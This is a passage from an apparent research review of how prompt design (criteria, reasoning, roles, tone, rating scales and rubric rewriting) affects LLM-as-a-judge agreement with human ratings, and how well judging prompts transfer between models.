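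The same features can help when the judge compares two answers. The best human-designed prompt in Wen and colleagues' comparison tests used a reference answer and questions about the specific task. It raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 61.9% to 72.4% on LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which of two answers follows an instruction. Advice about comparison prompts therefore may not apply to scoring prompts.

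The best number of scored examples also differed between the two judges. On average, GPT-4o-mini did best with ten and worst with none, while Qwen2.5-14B did best with three and worst with ten. Here too, the spreads are wider than the differences between the averages.

The order of the blocks mattered a little. Both judges tended to do better when the task description came first, and worst when the text to be judged came first and the task description last. The gap between the best and worst orders was about 0.03 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.02 for Qwen. Yet the search chose that worst order for judging the complexity of stories, and a prompt with no criteria for judging the coherence of chat replies. Some of these odd choices may be due to luck, but they also show that the averages are a poor guide to what works best on a particular task.

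### Criteria

The tiny advantage for human-written criteria is surprising because other studies find that criteria matter a great deal. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, call them critical for reliability. *RAVEL* (2026) tested their effect by removing parts of a judging prompt. It checked whether the judge's scores put pairs of texts in the same order as people's scores did, using texts that models had written for 200 writing tasks. Including the rubric and a list of desired traits improved agreement by 11% to 13.5%. Without the rubric, the judge agreed with people on 72% to 78% of pairs, depending on the task.

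The most likely explanation for the difference is that some criteria give the judge more new information than others. Wen and colleagues' prompts always name the quality being judged, and a model's training data contains many discussions of terms like "coherence" or "fluency", so a general definition adds little. A rubric for a particular writing task can include requirements that the judge would not otherwise apply, and so can the human rubrics in *RubricBench*, which helped so much. None of these studies varied how informative the criteria were, so this explanation is a guess.

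Incorrect criteria can also make a judge less reliable. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studied a judge that decides whether a software fix is valid. With draft rubrics, its agreement with human raters was only fair (Cohen's κ of 0.38). After experts removed errors and unnecessary constraints from the rubrics, agreement improved considerably, and precision, the share of accepted fixes that were valid, rose from 0.60 to 0.65.

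### Steps and explanations

Some prompts ask for reasoning by listing steps for the judge to follow, as Qwen's inverse prompt does, while others tell the judge to explain itself before giving a verdict. Wen and colleagues estimated that neither made much difference on average. Yamauchi and colleagues likewise found that reasoning before the verdict adds little when the criteria are clear.

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, found a much larger benefit. Their judges decided whether an answer met a specific requirement from the user's instructions. The researchers varied whether the judge gave its reasons first and whether it checked one requirement per call or a whole list at once. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on requirements that answers met and on those they failed. Guessing would give 50%.

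| Judge and method | Verdict only | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, whole list | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, one requirement per call | 69.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1, whole list | 63.4% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1, one requirement per call | 75.5% | 82.2% |

Giving reasons first added 7 to 9 percentage points, and checking requirements separately added 7 to 12. Combining the two also brought different judges' scores closer together. When GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and a large Qwen3 model checked whole lists of requirements without reasoning, their scores for the same set of answers ranged from 55% to 80%. With separate checks and reasoning, they ranged from 62% to 74%.

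The type of task probably explains much of the contrast with HPSS. A judge checking whether an answer lists its steps in the required order has to find each step and compare positions, and writing this out helps. A score for how engaging a story is depends more on a general impression, and an explanation may do little to improve it.

The reference answers in *RUBRICEVAL* may also favour reasoning. Most came from a panel of models that checked one requirement at a time and gave reasons, the same procedure that did best in the test. Part of the gain could therefore come from working more like the panel. This is unlikely to explain all of it, since people agreed with the reference answers 85% of the time in a sample of 160 cases.

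*RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers, also supports separate scoring. When GLM-4-Plus scored several qualities of an answer in one call, an anomalous score on one could affect the others. Scoring each quality separately reduced this problem, but it costs more because ten qualities take ten calls.

These findings mostly come from models that reason only when prompted to. Many current models reason internally before they answer, whether or not they are prompted to. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten of these models as judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The judges were given the correct answers to very hard questions and decided whether other answers were correct. Reducing internal reasoning from medium to low changed neither the judges' accuracy nor their leniency.

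That is some evidence that a prompt needn't do much to encourage reasoning in these models. But average accuracy was 96.5%, which left little room for improvement, and the models still do some reasoning at low effort. The labels also came partly from the judges' own majority votes. A harder task with human labels, such as rating stories, might give a different result.

### Assigning a role

Many judging prompts start by telling the model who it is, for instance an impartial judge or an experienced editor. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) tested this feature by itself. They took UMBRELA, a standard prompt for judging how relevant a document is to a search query, and added only one line at the top, which read "You are acting as" followed by a description.

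Some descriptions suited the task, such as a professional search quality rater or an expert in the subject. Others were deliberately unrelated. For a question about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing, one listed skills such as vendor negotiation and inventory forecasting.

The next table shows how much the added line changed the judge's agreement with human judgements. The measure is a version of Cohen's κ that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A negative number means the judge agreed with people more when the prompt didn't include the role. The short queries come from the DL20 collection and the open-ended ones from RAG24.

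| Judge model | Professional rater, short queries | Professional rater, open-ended queries | Unrelated skills, short queries | Unrelated skills, open-ended queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.074 | −0.090 | −0.049 | −0.095 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.013 | +0.005 | −0.005 | −0.006 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | −0.051 | −0.011 | +0.017 | −0.006 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −0.148 | −0.079 | −0.140 | −0.061 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | −0.024 | −0.003 | +0.039 | −0.002 |
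| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.015 | −0.021 | −0.193 | −0.173 |

The professional role helped GPT-4o-mini slightly and mostly hurt the other models. In seven of the twelve comparisons, a judge did better when the prompt gave it a role with unrelated skills than when it gave it the role of a professional rater. Qwen-2.5-72B got its best result in the whole study with the unrelated skills. Larger models seem to benefit very little from a fitting role, although an irrelevant one made Qwen-2.5-7B much worse.

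Agreement improved in only 26 of the 96 combinations of eight descriptions, six judges and two collections, and never by more than 0.039. Many of the small differences could be chance, because there were only 54 short queries and 86 open-ended ones. But every description lowered agreement for GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-8B on both collections, which is unlikely to be chance.

LLaMA-3.1-8B was also one of Hong and colleagues' judges. Its inverse prompt gave it an expert role and beat the human-written prompt. In the search tests, however, adding a role made this model worse in all 16 combinations of role and collection. The tasks differ, but the role seems unlikely to be why the inverse prompt did better.

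Adding a role to the prompt can also change how search systems rank. Without a role, the ranking based on LLaMA-3.1-8B's judgements of the short queries had a Kendall correlation of 0.902 with the human ranking. With a role, the correlation fell to between 0.627 and 0.849. For the larger models, adding a role usually changed the correlation little.

Mohtadi and colleagues designed their descriptions to test how easily the judges' verdicts change, and didn't try to write the best possible role. They also gave the judges short summaries instead of full documents, and all the models date from 2024. A role that adds information, such as the standards of a particular profession, might have a larger effect, but that information could equally go into the criteria.

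### Polite, urgent and threatening prompts

In *PrExMe!*, the largest test of how tone affects LLM judges, Leiter and Eger (2024) combined 24 task descriptions, ten output formats and three ways of asking for reasoning into 720 templates. They had seven open-weight models judge translations and summaries with every template, in more than 6.6 million calls.

The descriptions ranged from a neutral "Judge the quality" to polite, casual and enthusiastic versions. One offered to improve the model's program code as a reward, and another threatened to delete it. In the "urgent" version, the user's boss might fire them if the answer didn't come quickly.

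The table shows the tone and format of the best prompt for five of the models in the first round of tests. "Labels" means the judge chose from three words, which were either "bad", "neutral" and "good" or "catastrophic", "indifferent" and "marvelous".

| Judge model | English–German translation | Chinese–English translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | Enthusiastic; −1, 0 or 1 | Polite; labels | Urgent; labels |
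| Mixtral-8x7B | Casual; labels | Reward; labels | Neutral; labels |
| Tower-13B | Dire warning; labels | Urgent; labels | Dire warning; labels |
| Orca-13B | Neutral; −100 to 100 | Relaxed; −1.0 to 1.0 | Dire warning; −1.0 to 1.0 |
| Platypus2-70B | Dire warning; −100 to 100 | Casual; −100 to 100 | Emphasis; −100 to 100 |

For most models, the best tone changed with every task. Because hundreds of prompts were compared, the best prompt's tone may often be due to chance. The better choice between labels and numbers was much more consistent.

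Leiter and Eger also found a broad mix of tones in the top 2% of prompts for each task. The dire warning appeared in 21.4% of Tower's best prompts, whereas an even split among 24 tones would give about 4%. But this count includes a second round with only nine prompts, two of which contained the dire warning, so the high share partly reflects the limited choice of prompts in that round.

To measure stability, they ranked the tones by their median correlation with human ratings, changed another part of the prompt and ranked them again. A tone that really helps should stay near the top. When they changed the prompt to request step-by-step reasoning instead of a direct answer, the tones kept little of their original order. The order of output formats changed less, with a Kendall correlation of 0.65 between the two rankings.

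Newer controlled tests of tone mostly measure how well models answer questions. For *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and gave them to GPT-4o. Accuracy was 80.8% with very polite wording and 84.8% with very rude wording, a difference equivalent to two questions out of 50. Even if the effect is real, it may not carry over to judging, where the risk is that tone makes a model more generous or more severe.

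There is little reason, then, to spend time on the politeness of a judging prompt. Someone who tests several wordings on labelled examples may find that a strange one works best, but shouldn't expect the same to be true on another task.

### Labels or numbers

In the same experiment, different models did best with different output formats. Labels appeared in 90.2% of the best prompts for LLaMA-3-70B and in about 80% of those for Tower and Mixtral. Platypus2 and Orca did better with numbers, and labels appeared in only 21.7% and 8% of their best prompts, respectively. These two models shared some training data, which may be why they resemble each other. LLaMA-3-8B and Nous-Hermes-13B showed no clear pattern.

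The models were similarly split over step-by-step reasoning. Tower's best prompts asked for it 86.2% of the time, compared with 44.9% for Nous-Hermes, 23.9% for Platypus2 and under 10% for each of the other four models.

Two details of the method may have influenced these results. Leiter and Eger cut off every response after 180 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning and may have removed some final scores. They also found no readable score in 12.7% of the first-round responses to prompts without an example, and replaced each missing score with that template's average. A format could therefore do badly because the model didn't follow it, even if the model's judgement was sound. Current models follow format instructions much more reliably, so the prompts that worked best with these models are mainly of historical interest.

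The format could even change which model looked like the best judge. Switching from a 0–100 scale to a scale from −100 to 100 left the ranking of the models largely intact, but replacing "bad", "neutral" and "good" with "catastrophic", "indifferent" and "marvelous" changed it a lot. People may be reluctant to call an ordinary good translation "marvelous", and models trained on human text may reproduce that pattern.

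### Choosing a numerical scale

Evidence on numerical scales is more recent and at first seems contradictory. Wen and colleagues estimate that a 1–10 scale works better than 1–5 or 1–3. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and twelve graduate students score the same 150 items on three scales. They found the best agreement on 0–5 and the worst on 0–10, with 0–100 in between.

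The two studies measured different things. Wen and colleagues compared the judge's ranking with fixed human ratings. Li and colleagues collected new human scores on each scale and measured absolute agreement with an intraclass correlation. Like Krippendorff's α, and unlike a rank correlation, this measure falls when one rater consistently scores higher than another.

Li and colleagues also allowed fractions on every scale. A rater who couldn't decide between 3 and 4 out of 5 could give 3.5, so the 0–5 scale was no coarser than the others. A judge limited to 1, 2 and 3 gives many different texts the same score, which probably explains why the 1–3 scale did so badly for Wen and colleagues.

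Finer scores also did better in other studies. *RPC-Bench* compared whole numbers with decimals, using GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 as judges. Decimal scores agreed better with human judgements, while whole-number scores bunched together and hid small differences in quality.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested four scales by having their ten reasoning models rate more than 500 sentences for positivity and more than 500 for toxicity. Between 10 and 15 people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted the models' scores to that range. The average error per sentence was 0.44 points with the 0–100 scale and the 0–1 scale, which allowed decimals, compared with 0.55 when models used whole numbers from 1 to 7 or from −3 to 3. Some of this difference comes from rounding, because a judge limited to whole numbers can't match a human average of 3.5.

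Judges using the −3 to 3 scale rated sentences as 0.31 points more toxic than people did, on average. A judge might give a harmless sentence 0 to mean no toxicity, but 0 is the middle of this scale, so it converts to 4 out of 7 when the correct score is close to 1. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think this sort of confusion is the likely cause. The effect shrank with longer prompts that explained what each score meant.

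The best scale also depends on the material. Li and colleagues found that scales other than 0–5 worked better for some sets of texts, including the MT-Bench questions. The same model's scores on different scales matched closely for tasks with fairly objective answers, but much less closely for chatbot replies and summaries. So two studies that use different scales for such texts may reach different conclusions even if they use the same judge.

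For current models, though, these choices seem to matter less than the choice of judge model. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiments, changing the scale shifted a judge's average score by up to 0.93 points on the seven-point range, but most changes had a much smaller effect. The choice of model was the largest source of variation in both the ratings and the correctness verdicts, and no model was consistently the best.

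## Moving a prompt from one judge model to another

People often replace judge models because a better or cheaper one comes out or a company withdraws the old one. They then must decide whether to keep the prompt. Hong and colleagues argue that a judging prompt works best when it is tailored to the judge. To test this, they had specially trained versions of two judge models write inverse prompts, then gave each judge the other's prompts.

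### Swapping prompts between LLaMA and Qwen

The judges were LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The table gives average Spearman correlations with human ratings over the same five sets of texts as before.

| Judge model | LLaMA's inverse prompts | Qwen's inverse prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.423 | 0.384 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.448 | 0.484 |
| *Average of the two judges* | 0.436 | 0.434 |

Each judge did better with its own prompts, LLaMA by 0.039 and Qwen by 0.036. The averages in the bottom row are almost equal, so neither inverse model writes better prompts overall. The difference must come from how well a prompt matches the judge.

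Prompts can be compared fairly only when the same judge uses them. LLaMA's prompts scored higher with Qwen as the judge than with LLaMA, because Qwen is the better judge whichever prompts it uses. The paper's text mistakenly gives the score of Qwen's prompts with Qwen as the judge as 0.423 instead of 0.484.

The next table shows each judge's correlation with its own prompts minus its correlation with the borrowed ones.

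| Judge model | SummEval | QAGS (CNN/Daily Mail) | QAGS (XSUM) | Topical-Chat | WMT-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | +0.024 | +0.029 | +0.100 | +0.037 | +0.006 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.027 | +0.037 | +0.025 | +0.041 | +0.050 |

The experiment has no error bars, but the direction is the same in all five sets. If matching prompts to judges made no difference, the sum of the two figures in each column would be as likely to be negative as positive, and all five sums would be positive about 1 time in 32, though this assumes the sets are independent, which is only roughly true. All four versions of Qwen's own prompts from the experiment on removing the human score also scored higher than the 0.448 that Qwen reached with LLaMA's prompts.

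So the effect is probably real for these two judges. It is much less certain for other pairs, because nobody swapped prompts between any other model families.

The size of the effect matters for the comparison with human-written prompts.

| Judge model | Own inverse prompts | Borrowed inverse prompts | Best human-written prompt | Own forward prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.423 | 0.384 | 0.391 | 0.318 |
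| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.484 | 0.448 | 0.436 | 0.350 |

Overall, borrowed prompts scored slightly lower than human-written ones with LLaMA and slightly higher with Qwen, but each result depends on a single set of texts. With LLaMA, the borrowed prompts were slightly ahead on four sets and 0.071 behind on XSUM. With Qwen, their lead came from Topical-Chat, where the human-written prompt was a hasty adaptation. Without that set, the two are level.

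Averaged over both judges, inverse prompts beat human-written ones by 0.040 when each judge used its own inverse prompts, but by only 0.003 when it used the other judge's. With the swapped prompts, inverse prompts kept about 63% of their advantage over forward prompts with LLaMA and 73% with Qwen. Inverse prompts seem to have some general strengths that forward prompts lack, perhaps including a narrower set of criteria. They also seem to have a smaller benefit that is specific to the judge.

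### Using Qwen's prompts with GPT-4o-mini

Hong and colleagues also gave the prompts made for Qwen-2.5-7B to GPT-4o-mini, a closed model. Its average correlation was 0.533 when it used the inverse prompts and 0.434 when it used the forward prompts. Qwen had written both kinds, so this compares two kinds of prompt made for a different model.

The gap between the inverse and forward prompts was 0.134 with Qwen as the judge and 0.099 with GPT-4o-mini, about three quarters as large. Just over half of the GPT-4o-mini gap came from XSUM, where the forward prompts again did badly (0.311, against 0.568 for the inverse prompts). A second pair of prompts, from the models that Hong and colleagues had tuned themselves, gave a smaller gap of 0.041 (0.509 against 0.468).

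Part of a prompt's quality therefore carries over to a different and stronger judge. But the experiment didn't include human-written prompts or prompts that GPT-4o-mini had written for itself. In the swap between LLaMA and Qwen, borrowed inverse prompts also beat forward prompts easily but only tied with human-written ones, and the same could be true here.

The missing tailored prompt also affects the paper's comparison of Qwen-2.5-14B with GPT-4o-mini. Hong and colleagues point out that Qwen did better, by 0.540 to 0.533, but only Qwen was using prompts tailored to it. If the mismatch lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by as much as the mismatch between LLaMA and Qwen lowered scores, tailored prompts would put GPT-4o-mini ahead.

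### Rubrics that one model writes and others apply

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) studied only the criteria. In its framework, GER-Eval, a model reads a task description and writes its own criteria, each with a definition and a scale. A judge then uses them to score texts. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Mixtral-8x22B.

In a test of transfer, other models judged chat replies and summaries of biomedical papers using the rubrics that GPT-4o and Llama had written. The table shows the range of Krippendorff's α between the judges, from the worst criterion to the best.

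| Rubric written by | Chat replies | Biomedical summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.73 to 0.81 | −0.04 to 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 to 0.78 | −0.11 to 0.18 |

On chat replies, the judges agreed well on qualities like coherence and depth, but less well on creativity and humour. On biomedical summaries, they agreed on almost nothing. From this and other results, Siro and colleagues conclude that each model has its own "evaluation dialect", meaning that it understands its own criteria best, human criteria moderately well and other models' criteria worst.

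The data support only part of this. The evidence that models understand their own criteria is that a judge scored similarly with and without scored examples in the prompt. But any judge is likely to agree with itself more than with a different model, whoever wrote the rubric. Judges were also at least as consistent with human rubrics. The correlation between scores given with and without examples, averaged over the five models and four datasets, was 0.76 with human rubrics and 0.71 with the models' own.

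The biomedical result may be due more to the task than to the transfer. Even with the human rubric, the five judges' scores for those summaries had correlations with human ratings between −0.09 and 0.30. Judges whose scores are mostly noise won't agree with one another under any rubric. A fairer test would compare inter-judge agreement on the same summaries under a borrowed rubric and under the human one. It would also measure agreement with human ratings, because judges can agree with one another and all be wrong.

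*GrowLoop* (2026) does report human agreement, and with newer judges. It gave two judge models the same optimised rubric for chatbot conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched the experts' labels on 86.0% of responses and Claude Opus 4.6 on 83.6%, but with only 200 responses, that gap could easily be chance. The responses came from the training set, which probably inflates both figures. Neither model had its own rubric, so the result shows that a shared rubric can work well but not how much tailoring would add.

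### Prompts for other tasks

Few studies move judging prompts from one model to another, but several do this with prompts for other tasks. A prompt borrowed from another model usually helps less than one tailored to the model using it, and sometimes it makes performance worse.

*No Loss, No Gain* (2025) optimised prompts for five reasoning tasks with DeepSeek-V3 and then tested them on Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. The optimised prompts usually beat the starting prompts on these two models, but by less than with DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases GPT-4.1 did worse than with the starting prompts. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested more models, using chess puzzles. It made 49 attempts to use one model's optimised prompt with another model, of which 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and two made no difference.

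*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested borrowed prompts on ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another. This is the task nearest to judging, because a judge does much the same when it checks a summary against an article. Borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4%, and about 90% of individual answers matched those given with the recipient model's usual prompt.

A prompt can also fail completely on a new model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts down to the minimum that still worked with one model, then tested them on five others. Most transferred, but one shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five at one of the two temperature settings. Cutting a prompt this far for one model probably removes details that another model needs.

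Evidence also suggests that the best prompt for one model is a poor guide to the best prompt for another. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which several models' rankings of the same prompts had a Kendall's W of only 0.238, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). It also cites a finding that the best templates don't transfer even within one model family.

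This fits the results of swapping prompts between LLaMA and Qwen fairly well, but the tasks there have fixed answers, so they may not show how a new prompt changes a judge's scoring. A prompt borrowed from another model could leave a model's accuracy at chess unchanged and still make a judge noticeably harsher.

### Larger and newer judges

In practice, people more often upgrade to another model in the same family. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) kept the main prompt fixed and replaced the judge, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. The table shows how often the smallest and largest Qwen3 models agreed with the reference labels.

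| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% |

A judge almost 19 times as large did much better on LLMBar and somewhat better on Chatbot Arena, but the differences on the other two datasets were within the margin of error. Most of the gain on LLMBar came from the first increase in size, from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The MiniMax releases differed even less. Each upgrade to the next release changed accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points on the three datasets of paired answers, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

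Yang and colleagues conclude that upgrades are not interchangeable, so a new version needs checking on the task at hand. They didn't write a new prompt for each new judge, so their experiment can't show whether the old prompt limited the new judges' performance. An upgrade that brings no gain with the old prompt might still bring one with a better prompt.

*Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) optimised prompts for a smaller "Flash" model on a bracket-matching puzzle, then gave them to the larger "Pro" model from the same line. Pro's success rate rose from 72.5% to 80%, still below the 91% that Flash reached with the same prompts. The researchers note that the prompts could be improved further for Pro.

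### Do stronger judges depend less on the prompt?

Transferring prompts between judge models would become less of a problem over time if stronger models understood any reasonable prompt equally well. The best-known evidence that prompts become less effective on newer models comes from school mathematics. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, compared a simple request to think step by step with a strict prompt that forbade outside knowledge and common sense.

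GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 problems with the strict prompt and 93 with the simple one. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. With the simple prompt, GPT-4o subtracted the absent guests twice, an error the strict rules prevented. GPT-5 did worse with the strict prompt, solving 94.0% of 1,317 problems compared with 96.4% with the simple one, because it followed the rules too literally.

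With the rules, GPT-5 solved about 31 fewer problems, while GPT-4o solved only four more, which could be chance. The evidence that the rules hurt GPT-5 is therefore stronger than the evidence that they helped GPT-4o. Khan didn't test judging, but the same problem could arise there, because prompt search often adds rules to correct one judge's mistakes, and a later model may not make those mistakes.

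For judge models, the evidence is mixed. In a small check on LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found that stronger judges' results varied less from prompt to prompt. Stronger judges also changed their verdicts less often when the two answers swapped places. Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict 32% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for the stronger MiniMax models.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) ran a larger test in *JudgeSense*, with 25 judges from six providers. Each judge saw every item four times, twice with each of two wordings of the instructions. If a judge repeats its verdict 96% of the time with identical wording and 90% of the time across the two wordings, then rewording lowers its consistency by six percentage points. The other 4% is noise, since those verdicts change even when the wording doesn't. Rewording lowered consistency on all four tasks, and by far the most on rating the coherence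 of summaries from 1 to 5. Within a single model family, the number of parameters didn't predict how stable a judge was.

These measures only capture stability, so a judge that makes the same mistake under both wordings counts as perfectly stable. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared current models' scores with human ratings at three levels of prompt detail. When the judges rated how positive a sentence was, detail made almost no difference to their agreement with humans (α stayed between 0.963 and 0.964). For toxicity, longer prompts raised α from 0.910 to 0.941, probably in part because they clarified what zero meant on the scale from −3 to 3.

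On their other task, deciding whether answers were correct, detailed prompts barely changed accuracy but made judges stricter. The share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points. Switching models changed that share by up to 56.1 points. With accuracy averaging 96.5%, a judge made only about 21 errors on 600 items, so a handful of answers can change these shares substantially.

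*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) also found that replacing the judge model affected verdicts more than rewording the prompt. Qwen3.5-397B gave the same verdict on 92% of conversations under two different prompts, while its agreement with other judges was between 77% and 90%. This result comes from only one model and one change of prompt.

Strong judges probably depend less on how a simple request is worded, but they still depend on the prompt's content. Human rubrics helped GPT-5.1 at least as much as GPT-4o-mini in *RubricBench*, and prompt search helped DeepSeek-v4-Flash far more than the small Qwen3-8B. A good rubric is therefore probably worth keeping when the judge is upgraded, but instructions that compensate for an old model's habits are less likely to be.

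### Why a prompt might suit one model

Hong and colleagues suggest that models from different families interpret instructions differently because of how their developers trained and tuned them. Qwen's inverse prompts are formal and LLaMA's are conversational, which they take as a sign that the two models work best with different styles. But they didn't rewrite either model's prompts in the other's style to see whether the scores changed.

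Some of their other results provide a rough test of the effect of tuning. They gave the official judges inverse prompts made for white-box judges they had built themselves, which have the same base models but much less tuning. This changes the tuning but keeps the base model, whereas moving a prompt between LLaMA and Qwen changes both.

| Official judge | Own prompts | Prompts for a judge with the same base model | Prompts for a judge from the other family |
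|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.423 | 0.420 | 0.384 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.484 | 0.456 | 0.448 |

The results suggest a different cause of the loss for each judge. With LLaMA, changing the tuning caused almost no loss, so the loss seems to come from the different base model. With Qwen, changing the tuning alone accounts for 0.028 of the total loss of 0.036. Random variation between generated prompts could explain part of this, but one figure per cell isn't enough to tell.

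A model's familiarity with certain formats may also affect how well a prompt transfers. In Leiter and Eger's tests, the two models that did better with numbers than with word labels shared some training data. *APO-DD* (2026) tested formats more directly, though on a different task, separating overlapping conversations in a group chat. It optimised either the instructions or the layout of the chat for Qwen3.5-9B, then used the results with Gemma-4-12B. On Gemma, the new instructions never did worse than the original prompt, but the new layouts did worse in most cases, even though they had consistently helped Qwen. This suggests that layout is more specific to a model than the task description is, although the two weren't fully separated, since at least one of the optimised layouts also included some instructions.

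A simpler explanation is that a judge sometimes fails to follow a borrowed prompt's output format, so the program can't read its score. Hong and colleagues don't report how often this happened, though it would be easy to check. The check would matter most for LLaMA's results on XSUM with Qwen's prompt, where it lost 0.100, about half of its total loss.

Swapping inverse prompts between the judges that Hong and colleagues tuned themselves could also separate the effect of the base model from that of tuning. The LLaMA and Qwen versions were tuned on exactly the same instructions and answers, so if each still did better with its own inverse prompts, the difference would have to come from the base models. Hong and colleagues had everything they needed for this swap but don't report it.

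## Why clearer wording can leave agreement with people unchanged

An alternative to tailoring a prompt to each judge is to rewrite the unclear parts until every judge interprets them the same way. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026 with current models and three datasets. After the rewriting, the judges agreed with each other much more on one dataset, but their agreement with people did not detectably improve on any of the three.

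### Finding and rewriting the disputed clauses

If several judges apply the same criteria to the same text and reach different verdicts, the criteria may be ambiguous. The disagreement could then show which clauses need clarifying, without human ratings.

The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5.5 also served as the editor. The datasets were SummEval, HealthBench and Topical-Chat, and the starting criteria came from the guidelines for their human annotators. The procedure had four steps:

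1. The editor split the criteria for each quality into single requirements, or clauses. HealthBench's 34 criteria stayed as they were. This gave 75 clauses in all.
2. Each judge gave a verdict on every clause (pass, fail or not applicable) for a fifth of the texts, with a short reason.
3. Han and Kim calculated how often pairs of judges disagreed about each clause. Five judges make ten pairs, so a text that three judges pass and two fail counts as six disagreements out of ten. They selected the most disputed clauses, up to five per quality and never more than half of them.
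4. The editor rewrote each selected clause once, after seeing the texts that had split the judges and the judges' reasons. If all five judges had passed some texts and failed others on that clause, up to two pairs of these texts went into the prompt as examples.

Rewriting any clause might help, especially if the new version includes examples. Han and Kim therefore had the same editor make a control version by rewriting 23 clauses chosen at random from those not selected, the same number as in the targeted version. They also tested the split-up criteria without rewriting, and a version in which the editor rewrote the original criteria in one pass without knowing where the judges disagreed.

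The experiment took 129,770 requests, and the evaluation calls cost about $237. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before running it, but recorded them in their own version-controlled files rather than an outside registry. They decided in advance to count a change in Krippendorff's α between the judges as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

### More agreement between judges, but not with people

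The table gives the nine main comparisons, with 95% intervals in brackets. Agreement with people is measured by Kendall's τ for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's ρ for Topical-Chat.

| Dataset | Inter-judge α, disputed clauses rewritten minus original | Human agreement, disputed clauses rewritten minus original | Inter-judge α, disputed clauses rewritten minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
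| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) |
| Topical-Chat | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses more clearly made the judges agree more with each other, and rewriting other clauses did not. So the judges' disagreements showed where they read the criteria differently. But their agreement with the expert ratings hardly changed.

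The other two datasets showed no effect by the standards set in advance. The rise in α on Topical-Chat was too small to count as an effect, and the fall in human agreement on HealthBench was not significant after correction for nine tests (p = 0.155). The method also had limited scope on HealthBench, because the editor rewrote only five of the 34 criteria. These five covered 120 of the 799 test cases, and none had suitable examples.

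The next table shows the levels for each version of the criteria.

| Version | SummEval α | SummEval τ | HealthBench α | HealthBench F1 | Topical-Chat α | Topical-Chat ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 | 0.375 | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.730 |
| Split into a list | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.358 | 0.681 | 0.663 | 0.730 |
| List, disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 | 0.362 | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.735 |
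| List, other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 | 0.359 | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.748 |
| One-pass rewrite | 0.570 | 0.501 | 0.389 | 0.689 | 0.647 | 0.732 |

The one-pass rewrite barely changed agreement with people. In comparisons on the same texts, agreement changed by 0.000 on SummEval, 0.006 on HealthBench and 0.002 on Topical-Chat.

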